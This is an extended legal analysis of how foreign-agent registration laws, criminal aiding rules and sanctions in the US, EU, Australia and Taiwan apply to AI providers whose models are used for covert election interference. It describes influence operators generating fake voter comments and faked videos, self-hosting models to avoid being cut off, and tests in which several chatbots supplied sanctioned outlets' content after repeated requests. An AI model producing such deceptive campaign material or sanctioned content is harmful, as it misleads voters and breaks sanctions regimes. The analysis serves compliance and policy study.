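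The definition of communications activity in Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme Act is wider than FARA's definition of a publicity agent in one respect: it covers producing material for somebody else to distribute, as well as distributing it to the public. A company that generates 10,000 comments is closer to producing than to distributing. The Act has an exception for disseminators, which broadly covers businesses that pass on other people's material in the ordinary course of their work, with conditions about making the source clear. The exception suits a broadcaster or a social network, but not a company whose model composed the text. A provider that relied on it would have to argue that the customer was the real producer.

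The provider has a better defence elsewhere in the Act. A person acts on behalf of a foreign principal only if, at the time of the arrangement or request, both the person and the principal knew or expected that the person would or might undertake the activity in circumstances that the scheme covers. The contractor and the state meet that condition, but the provider, two steps removed with a reseller in between, does not. If RM's case had arisen in Australia, its claim to know nothing about the programmes would at least have been relevant, and as a business passing on someone else's broadcasts it might have fallen within the exception.

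The scheme's weakness is that covert actors do not register. Malcolm Turnbull, whose government introduced it, complained to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security in 2023 that the register apparently showed nobody in Australia with links to the United Front Work Department, the Chinese Communist Party body that cultivates supporters outside the party. The committee reported in March 2024 that the scheme had significant flaws and called for substantial reform. It was concerned about people who should have been on the register but were not. A stronger duty on them would still not cover an AI model provider unless Parliament also changed what a person has to know before the duty applies.

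### The EU directive and Taiwan's bill

The nearest European counterpart is the European Commission's 2023 draft directive on lobbying for third countries. It would require people who provide paid "interest representation" for a non-EU government to join a national register and keep records. It covers efforts to influence policy, legislation and public decisions, so it is a poor fit for a fake confession attributed to a candidate. Breaches would lead to fines, not prison.

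The proposal has a helpful exclusion for providers. It exempts "ancillary" activities, which support lobbying without directly influencing its content, such as printing a brochure. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers language models. Correcting the spelling in a lobbyist's finished letter is similar to printing, but a model that lists the five best arguments against a tariff is supplying content. Even then, the company providing the model has no view on the tariff and no dealings with the foreign government, which is probably a better reason to exclude it. The wording could still change in the coming talks with the European Parliament.

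Taiwan's existing ban on campaigning for an infiltration source applies mainly around elections and referendums. Lin I-chin, a DPP legislator, and 19 colleagues want to add a disclosure duty that does not depend on the electoral calendar. Under their draft amendments to the Anti-Infiltration Act, as the Taipei Times described them, a person or group becomes a "gray zone actor" by meeting any one of four criteria:

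- repeatedly joining political "united front" activities that organisations affiliated with hostile powers put on
- acting as an intermediary who brings others into those activities
- engaging in propaganda that echoes those organisations' political objectives
- acting as an intermediary who brings others into that propaganda

Gray zone actors who take money from an infiltration source, directly or through others, would have to report it to the Ministry of Justice. The maximum penalty for failing to report, filing a false report or obstructing an inspection would be three years in prison plus an NT$5 million fine (about US$159,000). The main targets are social media influencers paid by Beijing. If an influencer used a chatbot to write scripts, only the influencer, not the chatbot's provider, would have to declare the money.

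A prosecutor could try to apply the fourth criterion to a provider whose tools bring people into propaganda work, and could argue that the contractor's subscription is indirect funding. Both arguments would be weak, because the provider recruits nobody and a subscription is payment for a service. Critics have a separate concern that the criterion about echoing is vague enough to be misused. The DPP governs without a legislative majority, so the draft would need opposition votes to pass.

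### When the provider is itself foreign-owned

The first half of FARA's test is easy to meet if the provider has a foreign owner rather than a foreign customer. Covington's guide lists an American subsidiary's foreign parent as an example of a foreign principal, and a subsidiary ordinarily follows its parent's instructions. Running a public chatbot might then count as disseminating information "of any kind". FARA's exclusion for news organisations would not help, because it requires at least 80 per cent American ownership and no foreign financing or control.

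The commercial exemption is therefore almost the only thing keeping the American branch of a foreign AI company off the register. That exemption should be enough for a French or Korean company selling coding help. A branch that lobbies Congress for its parent can usually register under the ordinary lobbying law instead, unless a foreign government is the main beneficiary.

Chinese models are the difficult case. China requires public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a model trained to comply may give American users Beijing's account of Taiwan. The Justice Department could argue that a company distributing such a model in the United States directly promotes a foreign government's political interests, which would end the exemption. The company could reply that it was obeying a Chinese content law and sought only subscription revenue from Americans. The company's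 argument seems stronger than the department's as long as the slant is a by-product of domestic censorship, but evidence that officials had asked for particular answers to American users would weaken it considerably.

One of the 17 opinions supports this. In October 2024 the department told an American media company with a foreign corporate owner to register, partly because a loan from the parent was paying for its launch. But much of the analysis concerned the company's commitments to advance a foreign country's goals. Many technology companies start with a loan from a parent, so if the loan alone were enough, the rule would cover many of them.

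Ownership matters less in Australia, where a private parent company is a foreign principal only if it is tied to a government, for instance because the government owns more than 15 per cent of its shares or can direct its board. In Taiwan the test is whether a hostile power set up the company or controls it in substance. A Chinese AI company that met this test would itself be an infiltration source. Under Lin's draft, a Taiwanese influencer who met any of the four criteria and accepted sponsorship from that company would have to report the money.

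## Criminal liability for helping covert interference

A company can be criminally liable for a customer's campaign in two ways. It may commit an interference offence itself, or it may be an accomplice to the customer's offence. An accomplice has to do something that helps and, in nearly every legal system, has to know something about what the help is for. Sanctions are the main exception to the knowledge requirement because they impose strict liability. In the running example, the provider helps from the first prompt, because its computers generate the comments and the clip, but prosecutors would look at what the staff learned a week before the vote and what the company did next.

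### Taiwan's Anti-Infiltration Act

The Act forbids a short list of acts when somebody does them on an infiltration source's instructions, on its commission or with its funding. In the official text from Taiwan's Presidential Office, the acts are:

- giving political donations, or money for referendum campaigning
- campaigning in an election, in any of the ways that two provisions of the election laws list, such as promoting a candidate on the internet
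- lobbying
- disrupting a lawful assembly, or committing certain public order offences
- committing any of the crimes in the election and referendum laws

Illegal donations and campaigning carry up to five years in prison and a fine of up to NT$10 million (about US$318,000). Lobbying usually leads only to a fine, but it carries up to three years in prison if it concerns defence, foreign affairs or China policy and touches on national security or state secrets. For the last two items, the Act increases the sentence for the underlying crime by up to half.

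*Taiwanese Assessments and Responses to ‘United Front’ Threats*, published by the Indian defence institute IDSA, includes "spreading disinformation" in its summary of the banned acts. The Act contains no separate offence of that kind. It covers disinformation through the election laws, which already make it a crime to spread falsehoods to get a candidate elected or defeated.

The list of campaign acts covers promoting a candidate, but the contractor only attacks one. A prosecutor could argue that attacking one candidate promotes the rival. The faked confession would be easier to prosecute, because it is an election crime in its own right, and the Act then increases the sentence.

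The provider is unlikely to break the Act directly. It publishes nothing, and a subscription fee is unlikely to count as financial support under 資助, the Act's word for funding. A prompt is also unlikely to count as a commission, just as it is unlikely to count as tasking under FARA. Article 9 also covers anyone who accepts a commission from an infiltration source and passes it on, which would apply to the contractor if it hired a troll farm. When President Tsai Ing-wen promulgated the Act in January 2020, she stressed that it prohibited only a handful of actions and would not affect normal exchanges with China, CNA reported. The prohibited actions do not include selling model access to a Chinese customer.

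Taiwan's general Criminal Code punishes anyone who intentionally helps another person commit a crime, though the court may reduce the sentence. Intention here includes foreseeing a result and accepting it. Taiwanese courts have applied this rule to people who hand their bank accounts to strangers. An account holder who foresaw that a fraud ring might use the account and handed it over anyway can be convicted of aiding fraud.

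An AI provider that keeps serving an account after its abuse team has warned about it would be in a somewhat similar position. However, the staff would have to foresee the particular crime. For the increased sentence under the Anti-Infiltration Act, they would also have to foresee a hostile power's involvement, and thousands of fake local voices don't show who is paying. Payments in yuan, or a party official's briefing pasted into a prompt, would be much stronger evidence. Aiding the ordinary election crime is easier to prove, because the staff need only foresee that the customer will publish the fake confession to sway the vote, which is fairly obvious from the clip.

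### Why few cases succeed

Chung reported in *Taiwan targets Beijing-linked infiltration with push for stricter punishment* that prosecutors indicted 127 people in the Act's first six years, and that only five received final guilty verdicts, with average sentences of three to six months. These figures do not give a conviction rate, because some of the 127 may still be on trial. Su Chiao-hui, a DPP legislator, told a committee in January 2026 that 80 per cent of the cases investigated since 2023 had ended without a prosecution, according to the Taipei Times.

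Liang Wen-chieh, deputy minister of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, which handles China policy, told the committee that acquittals often reflected insufficient evidence rather than innocence. Liang said many cases require explicit proof linking a specific act to instructions from outside. The Act also applies only once a person has formally registered as a candidate.

An AI provider may hold the evidence that prosecutors lack. If a contractor asks a chatbot to turn a client's brief into 200 comments, the same log records both the client's instruction and what the contractor did with it. A provider in a Taiwanese case is therefore more likely to be a witness than a defendant, at least if it keeps its logs and stops serving the account.

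### Taiwan's pending amendments

The amendments that the Internal Administration Committee reviewed in January 2026 would set a minimum sentence of one year and extend the Act to "prospective candidates". The Ministry of Justice objected that there was no objective standard for identifying them. Neither change would alter what a helper has to know to be liable, but covering prospective candidates would matter to providers, because operators often start using personas long before candidates register.

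The review went no further than questions and answers. Newtalk's *反跨境鎮壓喊假的？* (2026) reports that in November, Chen Chao-tzu, a legislator from the opposition Taiwan People's Party, complained that the bill had stalled for nearly ten months without an article-by-article review. Chen blamed the DPP's committee chairs. Liang replied that the Cabinet did not yet have a complete draft of its own when the January review took place.

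According to *政院提修國安、反滲透法 反制中共跨境鎮壓* (2026), from Taiwan's public broadcaster 公視新聞網, the Cabinet and DPP legislators had put forward nearly 30 proposals to amend the Anti-Infiltration Act and the National Security Act by late October. The Taiwan People's Party had put forward one and the KMT none. Two of the proposals could concern companies that sell services.

One proposal, by the DPP legislators Wang Ting-yu and Wang Yi-chuan, would ban political propaganda on an infiltration source's instructions, commission or funding at any time, not just around elections. Offenders would pay between NT$100,000 and NT$500,000 (about US$3,200 to US$15,900), according to the Taipei Times. Wang Ting-yu said that local collaborators and "information companies" hired to do so were deploying large numbers of online trolls. A firm that sold AI-written posts as a managed service, knowing who the client was,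 would fit that description. A provider of general-purpose models would not be acting on an infiltration source's instructions.

The other is the Ministry of Justice's draft on transnational repression, meaning harassment or attacks across borders by a hostile power to frighten people into silence. Premier Cho Jung-tai said in October that surveillance, harassment and threats carried out on a hostile power's instructions, commission or funding must carry criminal penalties, according to 三立新聞網. On 18 November the justice minister, Cheng Ming-chien, told legislators that the draft was under Cabinet review and would increase penalties for helpers in Taiwan, such as private investigators who help follow people or gather information on them (報新聞, *跨國鎮壓擬入反滲透法*, 2026). An AI agent can do part of an investigator's job by compiling a dissident's addresses, relatives and habits from public sources.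 Whether its provider would count as a helper would depend on the draft's wording and on what the provider knew.

A separate draft would amend the National Intelligence Services Act. The Taipei Times reported in May 2026 that Lin I-chin and other DPP legislators wanted to define "cognitive warfare" as foreign or hostile forces using AI, information technology or other means to spread false or misleading information with intent to cause disruption, for example to government functions. The draft would also have internet providers share data. The existing Act, as Taiwan's Presidential Office published it in 2020, does not define the term. It defines intelligence work as collecting and using information that could affect national security, and countering foreign intelligence work against Taiwan.

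The new definition would not make anyone criminally liable. It matters to AI companies because of the data sharing, though it is uncertain whether "internet providers" includes them. A company that reads a customer's logs to answer an official request learns what they contain, and this changes its position under the rules on aiding from then on. One platform told the Open Culture Foundation, a Taiwanese non-profit, that it already receives more than 2,000 requests a year from Taiwanese authorities, and some officials pressed companies by pointing out that China's WeChat hands data over (Newtalk's *首份政府向數位平台索資報告*, 2026).

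TaiwanPlus' *Ruling Party Moves to Define, Counter Cognitive Warfare* describes the intelligence draft as a proposal by ruling-party legislators, and the draft seems to have gone no further. As of early December 2026, none of these amendments is law.

### Australia's two interference offences

Australia's offences carry much longer sentences and do not require a hostile power or an election. Division 92 of the Criminal Code contains an intentional and a reckless version of foreign interference, and both require three things:

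- The conduct has a link to a foreign principal.
- Some part of the conduct is covert or deceptive, or involves a threat of serious harm or a demand with menaces.
- The person has a certain state of mind about the effect.

The intentional offence, section 92.2, requires intent to influence an Australian political or governmental process or the exercise of a democratic right such as voting, to support a foreign principal's intelligence activities, or to prejudice national security. It carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. The reckless offence, section 92.3, requires recklessness about one of those effects and carries a maximum of 15 years. Each offence has a variant that covers influencing a particular person while hiding the foreign link from them.

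A person has the necessary link if they act "on behalf of, or in collaboration with" a foreign principal or somebody acting for one. The Code does not define collaboration, which in ordinary English means working together toward something. An engineer who tunes a model to a ministry's talking points and joins its weekly calls is collaborating under any reading. A shop does not collaborate with everyone who buys from it, and a provider that sells access on standard terms probably does not collaborate with its customers either, particularly if it sells through a reseller.

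The alternative link poses a greater risk to a seller. It is met if a foreign principal, or somebody acting for one, directs, funds or supervises the conduct. The contractor acts for the state, and the contractor's money pays for the computing that produces the comments. A court might decide that "funded" means more than paying a bill, or that selling through a reseller breaks the connection, but "funded" could more easily be read to cover a commercial sale than "collaboration" could.

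The mental elements are therefore a provider's main protection. The prosecution must prove that the person was at least reckless about the link to a foreign principal, though the person need not have a particular one in mind. Before the abuse team notices the campaign, the provider is not reckless and commits neither offence. Once it does, the risk that the material will influence voters is plain. The risk that a foreign principal is involved is arguable, but staff who had just read 10,000 comments praising the same foreign government might have trouble denying it.

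The provider would still have two defences. It could argue that its own conduct was neither covert nor deceptive, since it sold a service openly and the contractor deceived the voters. A prosecutor would answer that making a fake confession involves deception no matter who posts it. The provider could also argue that the risk was justifiable, for instance because it left the account open for two days while helping the police trace the customer. That would be a good defence if true, but keeping the account open for the revenue would not justify the risk.

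The Code also punishes people who aid an offence, but a helper must intend the help. Under the Code, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or know it will happen in the ordinary course of events. A provider that was certain about the campaign and carried on could meet that test. The case against a provider that only suspected the campaign would be stronger under the reckless offence itself.

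In December 2023, a jury found Di Sanh Duong, a Melbourne community leader, guilty of preparing for foreign interference, the first conviction under Division 92. The case concerned a hospital donation that Duong arranged with a federal minister's involvement, and it shows that the interference need not take place. It offers little guidance on sellers' liability, because Duong was accused of cultivating the minister personally. No court appears to have applied Division 92 to a technology company. The Attorney-General must consent to any prosecution.

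### American agency and conspiracy charges

The United States has no general offence of foreign interference, so prosecutors use several older crimes. One is Section 951, on agents of foreign governments, which carries up to ten years in prison. It applies to an "individual", which read literally means a human being, so it may threaten employees more than companies. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as a Saudi agent. He had looked up a Saudi critic's account details for payment. An employee of an AI company who gave a foreign official a dissident's chat history would be in much the same position.

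The provider in the running example has made no agreement with any government. The section's commercial exclusion would also protect it, unless the state paying it were Cuba or another country that the president designates for this purpose.

Conspiracy to defraud the United States, under Section 371 of the federal criminal code, requires an agreement to obstruct the government's lawful work by deceit and a step to carry it out. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. In February 2018 the special counsel Robert Mueller brought this charge against the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election. He alleged that the defendants had hidden who they were and so prevented the government from enforcing its rules on foreign spending and registration. A judge let the charge stand in November 2018, but before any trial the Justice Department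 dropped it against the only defendants that had appeared in court.

The contractor's campaign resembles the Russian one, so the charge would fit the contractor well. Whether it could also apply to the provider depends on when a sale becomes an agreement, and two Supreme Court cases from the 1940s still guide the answer. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Court held that selling sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers, even knowing what the goods were for, did not by itself make a business part of the distillers' conspiracy. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a drug wholesaler that had sold a country doctor huge quantities of morphine by post. Morphine was restricted, the quantities made no medical sense, and the company had encouraged them with discounts.

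Access to a chatbot is closer to sugar than to morphine, because nearly everybody who buys it has a lawful use. A company would move closer to the morphine case if its sales team noticed a customer using the chatbot to write in the voices of thousands of voters and offered that customer a bulk discount.

### Aiding and abetting after *Taamneh*

A person can be guilty of aiding a crime without joining the plan to commit it. Under Section 2 of the federal criminal code, aiding requires an act that furthers a federal crime and an intent to make that crime succeed. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court accepted that a person has that intent if they actively take part in a crime with full knowledge of its circumstances, early enough to walk away. Lying about a candidate is not a federal crime, so the helper would have to be charged with aiding the contractor's wilful failure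 to register, a conspiracy, or a breach of the ban on foreign election spending.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) is the leading modern case on when providing a service makes a company liable for helping users do wrong. In January 2017 a gunman from the Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a civil law that makes anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to terrorism liable for damages. They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their sites to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove the group.

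The Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding means conscious and culpable participation in someone else's wrong. The companies had opened their sites to the public and treated ISIS like any other user, their recommendation systems matched content to users regardless of what the content was, and nothing tied their services closely to the nightclub attack. Failing to remove ISIS was not participation, because they had no separate duty to do so. The Court left room for liability where a company offers a routine service in an unusual way, or where its help is so pervasive that it supports every wrong the customer commits.

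Much of that reasoning applies to an AI provider, which also sells to the public and treats its customers alike. But the provider's model makes the fake confession, whereas Twitter carried videos that ISIS had made, so it is hard to call the provider passive even if no human at the company is involved. The provider's better argument is that its software responds to the contractor exactly as it would to anyone else, and in *Taamneh* such indifference mattered as much as passivity.

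This argument is weaker once the provider has notice. The nightclub plaintiffs did not claim that the companies knew of the particular plot, but here the provider's abuse team is reviewing a particular account. Each new comment the model writes for that account is also an act of assistance, not a failure to remove something.

Later rulings have nevertheless favoured sellers. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of aiding unlawful sales by supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The Court unanimously held that this was not enough, because a seller can be indifferent to what some customers do without wanting to help them do it. *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* (2026) is closer to the running example. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, notices about specific subscribers who were pirating music, and a jury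 had awarded them $1 billion because Cox kept many of those subscribers connected. The Court reversed the finding of liability. It held that a service provider must intend its customers' infringement, not just know that it will happen, and that plaintiffs can show intent only if the provider encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it.

*Cox* is a copyright case and does not interpret the criminal statute, under which *Rosemond* still treats full knowledge as strong evidence of intent. Even so, a prosecutor would have to explain why a company that kept serving a known propagandist was more culpable than one that kept serving a known copyright infringer. The prosecutor would have a further problem in the running example, because the staff do not have full knowledge of any of the available federal crimes. They know that somebody is deceiving voters but not that a foreign state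 is behind it.

A company cannot safely avoid liability by refusing to find out whether it is helping covert interference. Under *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a person who believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it counts as knowing it. An executive's order to stop reading the contractor's logs, for fear of what they contain, could well be such a step, though merely failing to investigate further is not.

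### Offences in EU member states

The EU has no common offence of foreign interference, so liability depends on national criminal codes. Several member states have offences that cover at least some influence work:

| Member state | Conduct covered | Position of a seller |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Helping a foreign intelligence service operate in Denmark, including by influencing decisions or public opinion | Any form of help can count if the seller intends it |
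| France | Dealings with a foreign power that are likely to harm the nation's fundamental interests | Needs contact with the foreign side |
| Lithuania | Helping another state act against Lithuania | Any form of help can count if the seller intends it |
| Netherlands | Acting for a foreign power in ways that endanger important Dutch interests (since 2025) | Needs work for the foreign power |
| Poland | Spreading disinformation for a foreign intelligence service, to cause serious disruption | Covers the spreader, and sellers only as accomplices |
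| Sweden | Taking money from a foreign power to influence opinion on constitutional or security questions | A subscription fee is probably not money taken for that purpose |

Denmark's law comes closest to making covert election interference an offence. Legislators added the words on influencing opinion in 2019, and the maximum sentence doubles from six years to 12 if the influence concerns an election. But the offence requires the involvement of a foreign intelligence service, and the state in the running example may be paying from a different budget. France also passed a law in 2024 that increases the penalties for certain other crimes when someone commits them to serve a foreign power.

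Germany's offence of working as an agent for a foreign secret service is mainly about supplying information, so it does not fit a comment campaign well. However, German courts have developed unusually clear rules on when people commit a crime by doing ordinary work that helps a criminal. The help is criminal if the helper knows that the customer's only aim is to commit a crime. If the helper merely thinks this is possible, the help is generally lawful, unless the risk was so high that the helper in effect took the criminal's side.

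A provider with millions of customers is acting lawfully before its abuse team notices anything. Once the team has read the comments and seen the clip, a German court would have grounds to find that the provider is no longer acting lawfully if the account has no other traffic. The case would be harder to decide if the contractor also used its account for translation and spreadsheets.

### Whose knowledge counts

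American federal courts generally attribute to a company what an employee does and knows within the scope of the job, if the employee means at least partly to benefit the company. An abuse analyst's discovery therefore does not automatically become the company's knowledge. A federal appeals court went further in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) and added together what different employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to infer criminal intent from combined knowledge, so a company might not be guilty if an analyst knew about the comments and an accountant noticed a payment from a foreign ministry.

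Under Australia's Criminal Code, a company has the necessary intention, knowledge or recklessness if it expressly or tacitly permitted the offence. Prosecutors can prove this through the board, through a senior manager, or through a corporate culture that tolerated the offence or failed to require compliance. A company whose analysts regularly reported influence campaigns and whose managers regularly ignored the reports would be vulnerable on the last ground, even if no executive had read about the particular account. In Taiwan, if a company breaks the Anti-Infiltration Act, the court punishes the person responsible for the conduct and also fines the company.

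Closing the account ends the assistance, but the provider cannot recall the comments and the clip it has already delivered. Producing them does not make the provider an accomplice after the fact in any of these systems, because it did so before anyone noticed the misuse. Under the Australian Code, a helper is not liable if it withdrew before the offence took place and took all reasonable steps to prevent it. In a running campaign, that might mean warning the platforms as well as cutting off access.

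None of the offences requires the provider to report what it found. The American crime of concealing a felony, for example, requires an active step to hide it, so silence alone is lawful, but deleting the contractor's logs after reading them might not be. Taiwan's Act requires government agencies that learn of a breach to refer it to prosecutors, but places no such duty on companies. It rewards people who come forward, and an offender who surrenders in time to prevent serious harm to national security is exempt from punishment.

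## Sanctions that bar service to listed influence operators

US sanctions impose strict liability and depend on who the customer is. Once the Treasury Department blocks a person or organisation, American companies may not do business with them. A provider that sells a blocked propagandist a chatbot subscription violates the sanctions even if the customer uses it only for recipes. The abuse team's review of outputs, which matters a great deal under criminal law, therefore gives little protection against sanctions liability.

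### The American election order

President Trump's Executive Order 13848 (2018) lets the treasury secretary block the property of any foreign person who has engaged in, sponsored, concealed or otherwise been complicit in foreign interference in an American election. Interference includes covert or deceptive acts by a foreign government or its agents that aim to influence the result. The contractor's fake local accounts fit that definition if the candidate is running for Congress, but not if the candidate is running for mayor, because the order covers only federal elections. *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Foreign Interference* (2026) extended the emergency behind the order for a year from September 2026.

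Nobody under American jurisdiction may provide funds, goods or services, including access to a model, to a blocked person or receive any from one. The ban also covers any company at least 50 per cent owned by blocked persons, even if the company itself is not listed.

The ban might apply even if the contractor is not listed, because it covers any transaction that involves a blocked person's property. Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, is blocked. If GRU money paid for the contractor's account, the provider could be dealing in GRU property without having heard of either the contractor or the GRU. If the money came from an unlisted Chinese ministry, the same sale would not breach these rules. Sales to a contractor in Iran would be barred for a different reason, since the United States embargoes most services to the whole country, with some exceptions for personal communications.

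Listings often come too late to affect a campaign. The order gives the director of national intelligence 45 days after an election to assess interference, and gives two cabinet members another 45 days to report on its effects. The Treasury can act sooner, and on 27 September 2024 it sanctioned an Iranian who had broken into presidential campaign officials' accounts. But the government can list only people it has identified, and three weeks before the vote it may not know the contractor exists.

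### Penalties without fault

The maximum civil penalty is more than $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Actual penalties can be far smaller. The guidelines of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs the sanctions, set a starting point of half the transaction's value for a less serious violation that the company itself reports. That would be $1,000 if a blocked contractor had spent $2,000 on model access. OFAC then considers what managers knew, whether the company had a compliance programme and how well it cooperated.

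A wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. If the provider learned that the GRU was paying and kept the account open for another month, its violation would be closer to wilful. Finding 10,000 fake comments would not have that effect by itself.

Under the order, the Treasury can also block foreign persons who give "technological support" to election interference, so it could list a French or Chinese AI company but not an American one. It does not appear to have used this power against an AI provider, but it has listed a supplier of digital services under its counter-terrorism powers. In August 2026, according to its *Treasury Takes Action Against Violent Far-Left Terrorist Networks*, it sanctioned Autistici Inventati, an Italian entity that supplies digital architecture and tools.

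### The Moscow centre

On 31 December 2024 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation founded by the ultranationalist writer Aleksandr Dugin, and its director, Valery Korovin. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the GRU directed and financed the centre's work against the 2024 presidential election. Its staff used generative AI to write false stories for at least 100 websites that imitated news outlets, so that the stories seemed to confirm one another. They also manipulated a video to make baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate.

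According to the Treasury, the centre ran its AI tools on its own server to avoid foreign hosting companies that would block it. GRU money helped maintain the server and pay rent on the apartment that housed it, and also went to facilitators in the United States. The Treasury did not name the model or publish technical evidence for its allegations. If the model was open-weight, its developer had no account to close, and a ban on serving the centre would have affected only companies that dealt with it in other ways, such as by registering its websites. The listing came eight weeks after the election. Still, the fact that the centre hosted its own tools suggests that it took the risk of losing service seriously.

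On the same day, the Treasury listed the Cognitive Design Production Center, a subsidiary of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, for planning operations to stir up tension among American voters. The department did not accuse that group of using AI, and it does not appear to have listed anyone under the election order since.

### The exemption for information

The statute behind most US sanctions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, bars the president from regulating, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", such as books, films and news feeds. The election order incorporates this exemption, so a provider could argue that sending a chatbot's reply to Moscow is an exempt export of information.

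Treasury regulations in several sanctions programmes seriously weaken the argument. They limit the exemption to materials that were fully created and in existence at the date of the transaction, and they exclude substantive alterations and marketing services. A printed book qualifies, but the contractor's comments do not exist until the contractor asks for them. Rewriting a blocked outlet's article would probably count as an alteration.

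The provider could reply that Congress did not write the "fully created" limit into the statute. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on the exemption when they blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. But those restrictions would have stopped millions of Americans from exchanging videos, and refusing to serve one listed organisation is a much narrower measure. The exemption might fit an open-weight model better, because the file already exists when someone downloads it, but it is unsettled whether a model's weights are "informational material".

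### Whether model access is an economic resource in the EU

EU Regulation 2024/2642, adopted in October 2024, allows the Council to list people and organisations involved in Russia's destabilising activities, including election interference and coordinated information manipulation. In December 2025 the Council listed John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who runs a network of fake news sites. The regulation freezes listed persons' assets and forbids anyone to make funds or "economic resources" available to them. It covers only activities linked to Russia, so it would not apply to the Chinese operations against Taiwan.

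Unlike the American order, the regulation does not forbid all services. Whether a listed propagandist may have a chatbot account therefore depends on the definition of economic resources, which covers all assets, tangible or intangible, that are not funds but may be used to obtain funds, goods or services. The European Commission's guidance on media sanctions under an older regulation extends the term to internet services, content hosting and any other means by which listed entities could obtain funds. Model access seems to qualify under that guidance, since a listed outlet could use it to fill a website with articles and sell advertising. A provider could answer that a subscription the customer cannot resell is not an asset, and that the contractor wants votes rather than money. No court appears to have settled the point.

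The definition of economic resources matters mostly for free accounts. If a listed person pays, the money comes from frozen funds, and accepting it is a legal problem for the company under any definition. EU sanctions are also more lenient than American ones towards a company that was deceived, because they generally excuse anyone who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking the rules.

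### Chatbots that quote banned outlets

A separate EU ban concerns a model's output rather than who its customers are. Since March 2022, Article 2f of Regulation 833/2014 has forbidden "operators" to broadcast content from listed Russian outlets, such as the state broadcaster RT, or to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute" to broadcasting it.

In July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, interpreted "operator" broadly. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026) concerned three people in Germany suspected of posting RT Germany videos on a blog on four occasions in 2023. The blog was free to read, and its readers had donated about €60,000. The defendants argued that the ban applied only to commercial activity, and one also argued that it excluded isolated posts. The court disagreed, ruling that an operator is anyone directly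 or indirectly responsible for making the content available or transmitting it to the public, however little they publish and whether or not they earn money. In Germany a breach can lead to up to five years in prison.

The CJEU also held that the Commission's guidance, which had limited the ban to commercial or professional activity, was not binding and was too narrow. The Commission rewrote that passage within about two weeks. Under its guidance, the ban applies to search engines, social media and hosting services, but chatbots are not mentioned. The comparison between chatbots and search engines is getting stronger, however, because the Commission has classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, as Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* reports. That decision does not determine how the sanctions apply.

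Researchers have repeatedly found chatbots citing Russian state sources. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on five subjects related to the war in Ukraine. Analysts wrote three questions on each subject: a neutral one, a biased one and a "malicious" one that demanded support for a fixed opinion. They put all 15 questions to each chatbot in five languages, which gave 300 responses. They used new accounts and connected through Spain, France, Germany and Italy.

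About 18 per cent of the responses cited sources attributed to the Russian state. The share was 11 per cent for neutral questions, 18 per cent for biased ones and 24 per cent for malicious ones. With about 100 responses for each kind of question, the difference between neutral and malicious questions is probably real, but the smaller gaps might be due to chance. ChatGPT cited the most such sources and Gemini the fewest. The language of the question made little difference. Not all the sources were under EU sanctions, so the share of responses that could breach the ban is lower than 18 per cent.

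One RT article reached ChatGPT's answers through an Azerbaijani website that had reposted it, so blocking RT's own web addresses would not have kept it out. Maristany de las Casas recommended that chatbot providers exclude or label state-attributed sources, and asked the Commission to clarify how sanctions apply to chatbot answers.

Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, tested something closer to a plain breach in June and August 2026, when it asked chatbots for material from sanctioned outlets. According to The Insider, an investigative news site, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok provided it, including links and verbatim excerpts. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted at first but provided it after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused throughout, which is good evidence that a provider can comply if it chooses to.

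A reply that copies several paragraphs of an RT article and links to the original is probably covered by the ban. The provider could argue that it transmits nothing "to the public" because it answers one person at a time, but a search engine also shows its results to one person at a time. A paraphrase without a link is a harder case, because the words are no longer RT's. The Commission also accepts extracts that objectively inform people about what the outlets publish, which would help a provider whose chatbot quotes RT to explain why a claim is false. No court appears to have ruled on chatbots. A provider that has read the test results would struggle to claim it had no reasonable cause to suspect a problem.

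Citing a sanctioned group can also raise the question of whether the provider is making economic resources available to it. The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that the EU and the United States have sanctioned. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6 per cent of responses endorsed the group's material or treated it as legitimate, while 52 per cent rejected or debunked the claims in some way. OpenAI replied that the model tested was available only through its API and had since been retired.

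The Commission argues that displaying a listed person's content, even for free, can amount to giving that person economic resources because it brings visibility and advertising income. Links also bring visitors, and Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) reports an estimate that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025.

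National authorities enforce these sanctions, though not always the ones a company might expect. In Ireland, where several large AI companies have their European base, the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, states in *EU restrictive measures in response to situation in Ukraine* that it has no role in enforcing them.

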